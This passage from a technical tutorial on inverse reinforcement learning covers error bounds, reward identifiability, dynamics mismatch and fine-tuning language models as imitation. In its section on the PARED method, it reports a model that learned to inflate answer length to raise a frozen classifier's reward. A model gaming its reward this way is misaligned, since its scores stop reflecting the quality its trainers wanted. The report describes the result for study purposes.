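It shrinks at about $1/(2n)$, so it is typically 0.025 with 20 demonstrations and 0.005 with 100. (Strictly, its average is infinite, because all $n$ demonstrations might reach G and push $\hat\theta$ to infinity. With 20 demonstrations that happens 1.2% of the time, and a limit on the weights prevents it.)

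Sampling error also affects the entropy bound. The gap $H(\hat\pi) - H(E)$ is 0.188, but the true divergence is 0.339, because the term $\hat\theta\cdot(F(\hat\pi) - F(E))$ is no longer zero. A more cautious bound uses the worst end of a confidence interval for $F(E)$. For 18 successes in 20, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.683 to 0.988. With $\hat\theta = 1.504$, the bound on the divergence is 0.949 + 1.504 × (0.9 − 0.683) = 1.275, compared with 0.949 from $H(\hat\pi)$ alone.

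The learner could instead copy the observed action frequencies. This has no approximation error, but it estimates two free probabilities instead of one, so its estimation error is about $1/n$. The table gives typical total errors from these rules of thumb, excluding samples where the divergence is infinite.

| Demonstrations | Feature "reaches G" | Feature "uses $a_1$" | Copied frequencies | Chance that $a_2$ never appears |
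|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.319 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.295 | 0.027 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

With 20 demonstrations, a model fitted with one well-chosen feature does about as well as copying the observed action frequencies. But in 19% of samples $a_2$ never appears, so the copy gives it probability zero and the forward KL is infinite.

The usual remedy is to add one imaginary observation of each action before computing frequencies. If the 20 demonstrations contain $a_1$ 16 times and $a_3$ four times, the smoothed policy is (17/23, 1/23, 5/23), with a forward KL of 0.013. Smoothing makes the policy more uniform, and here the extra randomness brings the learner closer to the expert. The effect of smoothing fades as real observations accumulate, so it does no harm in the long run, whereas the bias from a fixed entropy bonus remains.

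### What sets the estimation error

With several features, the estimation error depends on how much the expert's totals vary between demonstrations and on how sharply the fit reacts to them. Let $\Sigma_E$ be the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals and $A$ the matrix of second derivatives of $g$ at the exact fit. An error $\Delta = \hat F - F(E)$ shifts the weights by about $A^{-1}\Delta$ and costs about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}A^{-1}\Delta$ nats. Averaging over samples gives

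$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi) \approx \frac{d_\star}{2n}, \qquad d_\star = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_E A^{-1}),$$

for an entropy weight of 1. The number $d_\star$ is the effective dimension. If the dynamics are deterministic and some weighting of the features reproduces the expert exactly, it equals the number of features $d$, provided none is redundant.

Otherwise the effective dimension can be larger or smaller. Suppose one feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on three actions and the expert averages 1. The fitted policy is uniform, with a variance of 2/3. An expert that splits its choices evenly between the actions with values 0 and 2 has a variance of 1 and an effective dimension of 1.5. An expert that always takes the middle action has an effective dimension of zero, because a single demonstration gives the exact feature total. Precise estimates don't imply a good imitation, since the approximation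 error for this second expert is still log 3 = 1.099.

### Maximum likelihood and the luck of the environment

There are two natural ways to fit a reward to data. Min-max inverse reinforcement learning selects the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable reward plus weighted entropy. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, this means minimising $g$ with $\hat F$ in place of $F(E)$. Maximum likelihood selects the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two objectives agree, up to the factor λ, when averaged over the expert's whole trajectory distribution.

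On a finite sample they can differ. Using the soft Bellman recursion on a single demonstration gives

$$-\lambda\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t \mid s_t) = \underbrace{\bar V_0 - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{min-max loss}} + \underbrace{V_0(s_0) - \bar V_0}_{\text{luck of the start}} + \underbrace{\sum_t\Big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s_t,a_t)V_{t+1}(s')\Big]}_{\text{luck of the transitions}}.$$

The luck terms average to zero over the expert's distribution but not over 20 demonstrations. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, they are always zero, so the two methods give the same answer on any data.

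For example, suppose an agent can either stay put or toss a fair coin, and the only feature is winning the toss. The expert tosses half the time, and in 20 demonstrations it happens to toss 10 times and win 7. Maximum likelihood uses the number of tosses, so it fits the correct tossing probability of 0.5. The min-max method has to match the 7 wins in 20 demonstrations, so it fits a probability of 0.7, which gives a divergence of 0.087. Its effective dimension here is 3, compared with 1 for maximum likelihood, so it needs about three times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy.

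Min-max fitting has a computational advantage because its loss is always convex in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step environment with random transitions in which the likelihood loss is 1.29 at one reward and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the usual guarantee that descent finds the best reward does not apply to the likelihood loss. It remains open whether any method for random environments is both computationally tractable and as accurate as the data allow.

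The equivalence also holds in the other direction. For any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities, we can use $\lambda\log\pi(a \mid s)$ as the reward for each policy $\pi$. Every state then has value zero, so the luck terms disappear, and min-max inverse reinforcement learning over these rewards is exactly behavioural cloning over the original policies, even when the dynamics are random.

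### The 1/n guarantee and its constants

The $1/(2n)$ rule is a large-sample approximation, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn into a guarantee for finite samples. They assume independent demonstrations, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, a weight vector no longer than $W$, and feature totals no longer than $B$ when counted from any step to the end. They also assume that no combination of features is redundant, so the smallest curvature of $g$ at the exact fit, $\kappa$, is positive. The learner needs the dynamics because it must compute the soft-optimal policy. The expert need not be soft-optimal for any of these rewards, and the demonstrations need not cover every state.

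With an entropy weight of 1, the estimation error is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$(1+S)\left[\frac{4d_\star\log(2/\delta)}{n} + \frac{32B^2\log^2(2/\delta)}{\kappa n^2}\right],$$

where $S = 4BW$ for deterministic dynamics and $4TBW$ for random ones. Once $n$ passes a threshold, a second version of the theorem replaces the factor $1+S$ with a fixed constant.

The constants in the bound are far from sharp. For "reaches G" in the example, $B$ is 1, $d_\star$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.16. Allowing weights up to 2 gives $S = 8$. With 100 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.8 nats, while the actual estimation error stays below roughly 0.02 nats in 95% of samples. With 10,000 demonstrations, the bound falls to 0.014 nats. The theorem is more useful for predicting how the error scales than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

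Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ demonstrations, so halving the bound took four times the data instead of twice, and they grew with the square of the horizon. The excess loss is at most the shift in the weights times the error in the feature totals, and the difference comes from how one bounds the shift. With 100 demonstrations, the error in the rate of reaching G is typically 0.04. Someone who knows only that both weights lie between −2 and 2 must allow for a shift of 4, which gives a bound of 0.16. But the actual shift is about the error divided by the curvature of the loss, or 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, which gives 0.01. To make this rigorous, one must show that the curvature doesn't drop too far between the two sets of weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that its relative rate of change is bounded.

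They also prove a lower bound, but on the error in the weights rather than on the divergence. For any learning method and large $n$, some expert causes a squared error, scaled by the curvature, of order $d/n$ at least half the time. This holds even if the expert's true weights are known to lie in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood. The constant in the proof is about 0.00014, so again only the rate is informative. The upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithms, when the dynamics are deterministic and some allowed reward reproduces the expert.

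### Behavioural cloning and other estimators

For behavioural cloning, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a $1/n$ rate without using the dynamics at all. If the expert belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ of policies, maximum likelihood over that class satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$h(P_E, P_{\hat\pi}) \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

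where $h$ is the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions. (Their definition of the distance is twice this one, so their bound has an extra factor of 2.) With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the distance is at most 0.017 with 95% confidence. The horizon does not appear in the formula. It matters only if longer tasks need more candidates, as they do when the policy has separate parameters for every step.

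Foster and colleagues use Hellinger distance because log loss has no upper limit. The copied policy (0.80, 0, 0.20) has an infinite forward KL from the expert, but its squared Hellinger distance is only 0.041. A finite-sample guarantee on forward KL needs an assumption that keeps the learner's probabilities away from zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use bounded rewards for this.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead require every candidate policy to give every action at least some minimum probability. They fit the policy by penalised maximum likelihood from one long run of $N$ steps, not from separate demonstrations. Successive steps resemble each other, so what counts is $N$ divided by the mixing time, roughly the number of steps the process takes to forget where it started. Their bound on the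 forward KL has the form

$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{approximation error}} + \sqrt{\text{estimation error}}\Big)^2,$$

up to a constant, with an estimation error of order $1/N$ apart from logarithms. This KL is an average per state under the expert's long-run distribution, so it is not directly comparable with a KL between whole trajectories. Expanding the square also produces a cross term. If the class does not contain the expert, that term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, and the constant may inflate the approximation error too. The exact split for fitted policies has neither problem.

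Belomestny and colleagues also treat the case in which the right features are unknown and a neural network must learn the soft action values. The rate depends on the number of state dimensions and on how smooth the values are. With four dimensions and values that have bounded slopes but no further smoothness, the error shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times the data. Halving the entropy weight multiplies the main term by about 2.5, since a smaller weight makes the policy change more abruptly between states.

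The choice between inverse reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe. Under deterministic dynamics, fitting $d$ reward weights gives an error of order $d/n$, as does fitting $d$ weights in a log-linear policy. A goal such as "reach the exit quickly" may take two or three reward weights, while the policy for reaching it in a large maze needs many more parameters. A habit like keeping to the left is easier to describe as a policy.

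### Supervised fine-tuning of language models

Text generation fits the deterministic case. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (word pieces) written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token appended. Only the prompt is random, and using the training prompts as the starting distribution removes that luck term as well. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give high probability to each token of the demonstrated answers, is behavioural cloning in this process. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly equates the fine-tuning objective with forward KL between whole answers.

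Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in three steps in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning is also an instance of entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning.

1. Treat the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens as soft action values $Q(s,a)$, with $V(s)$ as the matching soft state value, so that $\log\pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.
2. Define the reward of a token as $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$, where $s'$ is the text after adding it and $V$ is zero at the end. The model is soft-optimal for this reward.
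3. Add up the rewards along a demonstrated answer and subtract $V(s_0)$, the best achievable value from the prompt. The intermediate values cancel, and what remains is $\sum_t\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the log-likelihood that fine-tuning maximises.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar connection and adds a penalty to the likelihood for differences between successive values. It reports better performance and more diverse text, but the method is more complex.

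The equivalence gives fine-tuning a reward for every token, but no extra information about the expert. Li and colleagues define the reward as a token's log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a half-trained checkpoint. This reward was low for the altered digit in an overtime calculation where the correct factor, 1.2, had been changed to 2.2. Further reinforcement learning on these rewards improved win rates over the fine-tuned models across four pretrained models. The improvement is unlikely to reflect closer imitation, because the fine-tuned model is already optimal when the reward is the plain log-probability and the entropy weight is 1. Further training can change the model only if the reward or the weight is altered.

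One of their supporting theorems is weaker than it looks. It bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy. To do so, it assumes a strongly convex penalty on rewards and an optimum where the learner matches the expert exactly. Under those assumptions, the optimal reward is the one with the lowest penalty, regardless of the expert. The equivalence with fine-tuning also assumes no such penalty.

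The guarantee for linear rewards does not transfer directly either, because a language model has far more parameters than a typical fine-tuning set has answers, and those parameters do not enter the reward linearly. Approximation error can also have a larger effect under other measures. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when no model in the class matches the expert, next-token prediction can multiply the approximation error by a factor that grows with the length of the text, and that efficient algorithms are unlikely to do much better in the worst case.

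### Matching eight features instead of every token

Restricting the reward to a few features can also lower the estimation error for language models. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) describe such a method, PARED, in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Although the title refers to imitating humans, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations.

PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the shares of five topics, and length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to learn to tell demonstrations from answers by the model being trained. The log of the classifier's output is the reward, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The classifier can do no better than chance exactly when all 44 quantities have the same averages in the demonstrations and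 the model's answers. PARED therefore aims to match these averages over whole answers, not the distribution of tokens. Two answers with the same eight numbers get the same reward, like $a_1$ and $a_2$ when the only feature is reaching G.

The KL penalty serves the same purpose as entropy does elsewhere. Where the features don't determine the model's behaviour, the penalty favours the starting model, which for text is a far better default than uniformly random tokens. Like an entropy bonus in GAIL, it can also pull the model away from a perfect match.

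Wiliński and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen or Gemma model, which had not been trained on the demonstrations. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Setting | Fine-tuning alone | PARED alone | Fine-tuning, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
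| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other prompts, 4,000 demonstrations | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

The first two rows look like the trade-off in the three-action example. The restricted method does better with few demonstrations, but fine-tuning overtakes it with eight times as many. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, and win rates don't measure divergence. Some of the gain may also have come from the quality scores rather than imitation. The original Qwen model, trained directly on helpfulness and harmlessness without the classifier, won 72.4% of comparisons, about the same as with PARED alone. After fine-tuning, the direct method reached only 73.8% on Qwen but 75.9% on Gemma, well above PARED's 61.8%.

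The classifier has to keep learning during training. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it after the first fit, the fine-tuned Qwen model learned to write longer answers, which scored higher. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the demonstrations, and the model's win rate was 58.1% instead of 85.8%. Refitting the classifier on recent answers kept the average near 648 tokens.

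Wiliński and colleagues also measured a kernel-based distance between the two feature distributions. PARED reduced this distance by 69% on the main prompts and 78% on the others when training started from the original Qwen model, but by only 10% for Gemma. The classifier could still distinguish all three models' outputs from the demonstrations better than chance. When training started from a fine-tuned model, the distance grew, although fine-tuning first gave the highest win rate in three of the four settings.

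## Judging what a small divergence guarantees about performance

People who train a learner usually care about a score, such as how often a robot reaches the door, rather than the divergence itself. A small divergence limits how far the learner can score below the expert on any measure that has an upper limit. Feature matching rules out any loss on certain scores but gives no assurance about the others.

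### From KL divergence to return

Let $Y(\tau)$ be the return of a trajectory, and suppose that it always lies between 0 and $R$. The gap between expert and learner is

$$\mathbb{E}_E[Y] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y] = \sum_\tau \big(P_E(\tau) - P_\pi(\tau)\big)\,Y(\tau).$$

Let $A$ be the set of trajectories that the expert produces more often than the learner does, with probability $p$ under the expert and $q$ under the learner. The gap is largest when $Y$ equals $R$ on $A$ and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most $R(p-q)$, where $p-q$ is the total variation distance.

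Pinsker's inequality relates this distance to the KL divergence. Recording only whether a trajectory falls in $A$ summarises it, and summarising cannot increase a KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\pi) \ge p\log\frac pq + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side is zero at $q = p$, and its slope in $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$. Since $q(1-q)$ never exceeds 1/4, the slope is at least $4(q-p)$ in size, and integrating from $p$ to $q$ shows that the right-hand side is at least $2(p-q)^2$. Hence

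$$\mathbb{E}_E[Y] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y] \;\le\; R\,(p-q) \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\pi)}.$$

In the three-action example, the policy fitted to "reaches G" is (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), and its divergence from the expert equals the entropy gap, 0.294 nats. With $R = 1$, the bound on the performance gap is therefore 0.384. The next table compares this bound with the true performance gap for four rewards.

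| Reward | Expert's return | Learner's return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching G | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 for $a_1$ | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 for $a_2$ | 0.08 | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| 1 for $a_1$, 0.9 for $a_2$ | 0.792 | 0.760 | 0.032 |

The second row is the worst case. The only action the expert takes more often than the fitted policy does is $a_1$, so if only $a_1$ is rewarded, the lost return equals the full total variation distance of 0.32. If actions are discrete, an engineer who doesn't know the expert's entropy can replace the divergence with the fitted policy's entropy, 1.055, but this raises the bound to 0.726.

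Total variation is symmetric, so the same formula holds with the reverse KL, which gives 0.452 here and is the one to use when the forward KL is infinite. Long trajectories can easily push the divergence above 2 nats, where Pinsker's bound exceeds $R$ and is useless. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces the square root with $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which stays below 1 but gives a weaker bound for small divergences.

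Because the bound grows with the square root of the divergence, a divergence of 0.01 nats still allows a loss of 7% of $R$, and if the divergence falls as $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, the bound falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. The guarantee is much better when the expert is deterministic. On any trajectory the expert produces, the ratio $P_\pi/P_E$ is then the product of the learner's action probabilities. The total variation distance is the average of one minus this product over the expert's trajectories. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at most $1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, which is at most the KL, so a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a loss of only 1% of $R$.

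Foster and colleagues give a bound that covers both cases, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate it. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap is at most $\sqrt{Vh} + Rh$, where $h$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions and $V$ is the part of the variance in the expert's return that comes from the expert's own choices. A deterministic expert has $V = 0$, so the square-root term is zero.

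### How the horizon enters

If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, then $R$ equals the number of steps $T$. The trajectory KL also grows with $T$, so at $\varepsilon$ nats per step the bound is $T\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 2.8. For 100 steps at 0.01 nats each, the bound allows a loss of 71 out of 100 points. Comparing occupancies gives a somewhat tighter bound. The expected return is $T$ times the average reward under the occupancy measure, so the earlier bound of 0.505 on the occupancy KL limits the loss to 50 points. If a task gives a reward of 1 only for success at the end, $R$ is 1 however long the task takes.

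*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) quotes two standard bounds on the performance gap between learner and expert, for discounted rewards between −1 and 1. If the absolute differences between their occupancies add up to $\varepsilon_\rho$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon_\rho/(1-\gamma)$. If the absolute differences between their action probabilities add up to $\varepsilon_a$, on average over the states the expert visits, the gap is at most $\varepsilon_a/(1-\gamma)^2$. The second bound has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because one wrong action can lower the reward at every later step.

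Suppose an agent walking along a ledge earns 1 per step until it falls, and −1 per step forever after. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an expert that never steps off earns 100. A learner that steps off with probability 0.005 at each step has $\varepsilon_a = 0.01$ but earns only 34. The bound based on $\varepsilon_a$ allows a loss of 100, and the true loss is 66. The occupancies differ by 0.669, so the occupancy bound is 66.9, which is nearly exact. However, measuring the occupancy difference already requires observing the learner's falls.

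### Rewards inside and outside the features

If the reward is a weighted sum of the matched features, the performance gap is zero regardless of the KL and the horizon. Even the policy (0, 0.80, 0.20), whose forward KL is infinite, loses no reward if only reaching G is rewarded.

The features explain part of most real scores. One can subtract that part and apply Pinsker's inequality to the remainder, with the remainder's range in place of $R$. In the last row of the table, subtracting 0.9 for reaching G leaves 0.1 for $a_1$. The bound drops from 0.384 to 0.038, close to the true gap of 0.032. Subtraction doesn't help with a reward of 1 on $a_1$ alone, because no multiple of "reaches G" can reduce the difference between $a_1$ and $a_2$.

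A weaker guarantee holds when a method penalises mismatch instead of forbidding it. For a bounded class of rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the gap is at most $\lambda\Delta_H + 2\Delta_n$ for every reward in the class. Here $\Delta_H$ is the difference between the highest and lowest causal entropy that any policy can have, and $\Delta_n$ is the largest sampling error in the expert's return over the class. The first term comes from the entropy bonus and can greatly overstate the gap. With a weight of at most 1 on reaching G, exact data and $\lambda = 2$, this term is 2.2, but the learner reaches G 77% of the time and loses only 0.03. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the term is 0.011, which is small enough to be useful.

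This guarantee can hold even where no useful bound on trajectories exists. With continuous actions, small errors can compound, and Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that the loss of ordinary behavioural cloning can grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. A learner that knows the dynamics and matches the right features avoids this, but the demonstrations aren't enough to determine whether the features are right. Someone who knows what the task is for has to judge that, and anything that person would be upset to lose should probably be a feature.

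A small gap in return is also poor evidence of a small divergence. The simulated cheetah, for example, outran its expert while imitating it less closely.

### Imperfect experts and the helicopter experiment

A learner that earns exactly what the expert earns also loses the reward that the expert loses through mistakes. If B is a crash, the fitted policy crashes 20% of the time because the expert does. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat this as part of the definition of imitation learning, in which the agent is not generally meant to outperform the expert.

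One way around this problem is to keep the learned reward and discard the policy. In the example the fitted weight on G is positive, so a policy that maximises the learned reward always reaches G and never crashes. Ziebart and colleagues tried this with a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that was optimal for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. From these they learned a cost function and computed the optimal controller for it. Measured by the original cost, this controller did better than the noisy demonstrations, while one from maximum margin planning, an older method, did badly. Ziebart and colleagues explain that no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the features of the noisy flights, so that method could not find a cost function that fit them.

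They also state, without proof, that their controller can never do worse than the demonstrations on the original cost because that cost is quadratic. A short proof uses the facts that the simulator's dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and that the cost is quadratic in the state and action.

1. The matched features are the average squares and products of the state and action variables. Every quadratic cost is a weighted sum of these, so the fitted random policy has the same cost as the demonstrations, even though nobody has told the learner the true weights.
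2. For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the soft-optimal policy is the optimal controller plus Gaussian noise, whose size does not depend on the state.
3. Because the dynamics are linear, each state under the noisy policy is the state without action noise plus an independent error with mean zero. The average square of such a sum is the sum of the average squares. Removing the noise therefore cannot raise any quadratic cost that penalises deviations.

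For instance, suppose a controller halves the helicopter's offset at every step, while gusts add a variance of 0.3 and action noise adds another 0.3. The average squared offset settles at 0.8, compared with 0.4 without the action noise.

The third step fails for most other problems. Suppose the expert has a bad habit of taking $a_1$, which is worth 0, while the other two actions are worth 1. The expert and a policy fitted to "uses $a_1$" both earn 0.28. But the learned reward favours $a_1$, so the policy that maximises it always takes $a_1$ and earns 0. Maximising a learned reward removes random mistakes and amplifies systematic ones. Even a quadratic cost doesn't prevent systematic mistakes if the target also has to be learned. For example, a controller that learns from a pilot who always hovers a metre too far left will do the same.

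### Many rewards explain the same expert

Using a learned reward in this way assumes that the reward means something. But infinitely many rewards produce any given soft-optimal policy. Choose any function $\psi_t(s)$ of the state and time, with $\psi_T = 0$, and change the reward to

$$r'_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \psi_t(s) - \sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,\psi_{t+1}(s').$$

This is potential-based shaping. Suppose that the values at step $t+1$ have risen by $\psi_{t+1}$. This is true at the end, where the rise and the potential are both zero. In the soft Bellman recursion, the last term of $r'$ then cancels the rise in the next state's value, so $Q'_t(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + \psi_t(s)$. Since $\psi_t(s)$ is the same for every action, taking the logarithm of the sum of exponentials gives $V'_t(s) = V_t(s) + \psi_t(s)$. By induction, this holds at every step. The policy depends only on $Q_t - V_t$, so it has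 not changed.

Conversely, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by shaping. Demonstrations therefore identify the reward up to shaping, but only if the expert is soft-optimal for the true reward and the learner knows the dynamics, the entropy weight and the expert's exact trajectory distribution. If the entropy weight is unknown, so is the scale of the reward. Restricting rewards to weighted sums of features can make the weights unique if no combination of the features is a shaping term.

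Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that inferring differences in value from an expert's behaviour depends on Shannon entropy. Entropy regularisation gives every action a positive probability, so a learner can infer these differences from ratios of probabilities. Other regularisers allow probabilities of zero, and an action that the expert never takes could be slightly worse than the rest or disastrous. Safety constraints also make the reward harder to identify. A driver who keeps out of a bus lane may dislike the lane or may be obeying a rule. A learner that doesn't account for the rule will fit a reward that includes a penalty for breaking it, and that penalty will be wrong if the rule later changes.

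Rewards that differ only by shaping give the same policy in the original environment but can give different policies when the environment changes. In the three-action example, a reward of log 2 for arriving at G and a reward of log 2 for choosing $a_1$ or $a_2$ differ only by shaping, and both give (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If $a_2$ and $a_3$ swap effects, so that $a_3$ leads to G and $a_2$ to B, the reward for arriving gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which still reaches G 80% of the time. The reward for actions still gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which now reaches G 60% of the time. The 2023 paper proves that a reward carries over to arbitrary new dynamics and constraints only if the learner has identified it up to a constant.

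### When the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's

A learner can also perform poorly if it matches behaviour that works only in the expert's environment. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies a maximum causal entropy learner that exactly matches the state occupancy of an expert acting under slightly different dynamics. The rewards depend only on the state, since the right action for a goal may change with the dynamics.

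Let $d$ measure the mismatch: for each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities, and take the largest total. Compare the learner with one trained on an optimal expert in the learner's own environment. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the loss of return is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d.$$

Matching occupancies give equal returns, so the learner gets the same return in its own environment as the expert got in the other one. The loss is therefore the difference between the best returns available in the two environments. A mismatch of $d$ changes the expected value of the next state by at most $d\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the agent may lose up to this much at every step.

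Return to the ledge, and suppose that it is wet for the expert, whose foot slips with probability 0.005 at each step, and dry for the learner. The learner sees how much time the expert spends at the bottom and has to match it. On a dry ledge the only way to do so is to jump, with probability 0.005 at each step. It imitates the expert's bad luck on purpose, and loses 66 points where the bound allows 99. As slips become rarer, the ratio of the loss to the bound approaches one, so the bound is tight. (Viano and colleagues also call it tight, but in the three-state example they give, the agent can fall only at the first step, and the loss is smaller than the bound by a factor of $1-\gamma$.)

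With the environments reversed, no match exists, because a learner on a wet ledge cannot avoid falling sometimes. Viano and colleagues test for a match by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution. Passing this test does not guarantee that a match exists, although they state that it does, because the equations allow negative probabilities. Here they have a solution in which the learner stays on the ledge with probability 1.005 and jumps with probability −0.005.

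One remedy is to train against an opponent that takes control with a small probability and does the worst thing it can. In the three-state example, setting that probability to $d/2$ removes the loss entirely, because the opponent produces the falls needed to match the data and the learner has no reason to fall itself. However, the general bound for this method is worse than the ordinary one. In gridworld experiments, the robust learner performed well under large mismatches but sometimes did slightly worse under small ones. The main plots also show results for the best of several opponent strengths. An engineer without access to the true reward could not identify the best one and would have to set the strength from a rough estimate of $d$.

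The bound depends on the largest mismatch in any state, even one that is never visited. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a finer decomposition for learners that estimate the dynamics. An error in the estimate counts only in states the expert or the learner visits, and only to the extent that it changes the expected value of the next state. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lets the learner abstain, because ordinary imitation guarantees become vacuous under even modest changes in dynamics. The learner has full demonstrations from the training environment but only state recordings of the expert from the new one, such as dashcam footage from another city without the steering commands.

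### Other agents can exploit a perfect match

A lone learner that matches the expert's occupancy never reaches the states the expert avoided, so its behaviour there doesn't matter, but in a game other agents can take it to those states. The usual standard in games is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Bergerault and colleagues measure a learned set of policies by the most that any one player could gain this way. They show that this gain can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ even when the learners' state-action occupancy exactly matches the experts'.

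The construction, adapted from a 2024 paper by Tang and colleagues, has two players who share the same reward. Both experts play $a_1$ at the start, and the game enters a branch with zero reward. If player 1 played $a_2$ instead, the game would move to a state $s_1$, where the experts would play $a_3$ but the learners would play $a_1$. Neither pair ever reaches $s_1$, so their occupancies are identical. But a player 1 who deviates against the learned player 2 passes through $s_1$ to a branch with a reward of 1 at every step, and gains 99 points at $\gamma = 0.99$.

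(As printed, $s_1$ gives a reward of 1, so player 1 could also gain by deviating against the expert, and the expert is not quite at equilibrium. Setting this reward to zero fixes the problem if the expert's $a_3$ blocks the way to the rewarding branch, and the gain is still 98.) Since the players share their reward, the deviation helps both. If their interests were opposed, it would be an attack, and the experts would never have had occasion to demonstrate the missing defence.

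If the experts visit every state, exactly matching their state-action occupancies recovers the equilibrium, but matching only their state occupancies is not enough. In another game, the experts average 2/3 of a point per step, while learners with the same state occupancy lose 1 point per step because they fail to coordinate their actions.

When the match is only approximate, Bergerault and colleagues give a useful bound for experts with dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do. With $n$ players and an action mismatch of at most $\varepsilon_a$ each, no player can gain more than $2n\varepsilon_a/(1-\gamma)^2$ by deviating. For two players at $\gamma = 0.99$, the mismatch must be below 0.005 before this improves on the trivial limit of 200. In other games, the bound also depends on how far a player's best response can shift when the others change slightly. They suggest that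 entropy regularisation would keep this shift small by smoothing the best responses. Randomness in the experts would also help by taking them into states they would otherwise never visit, but in most games, experts who gave every action some probability would no longer be at an exact equilibrium.
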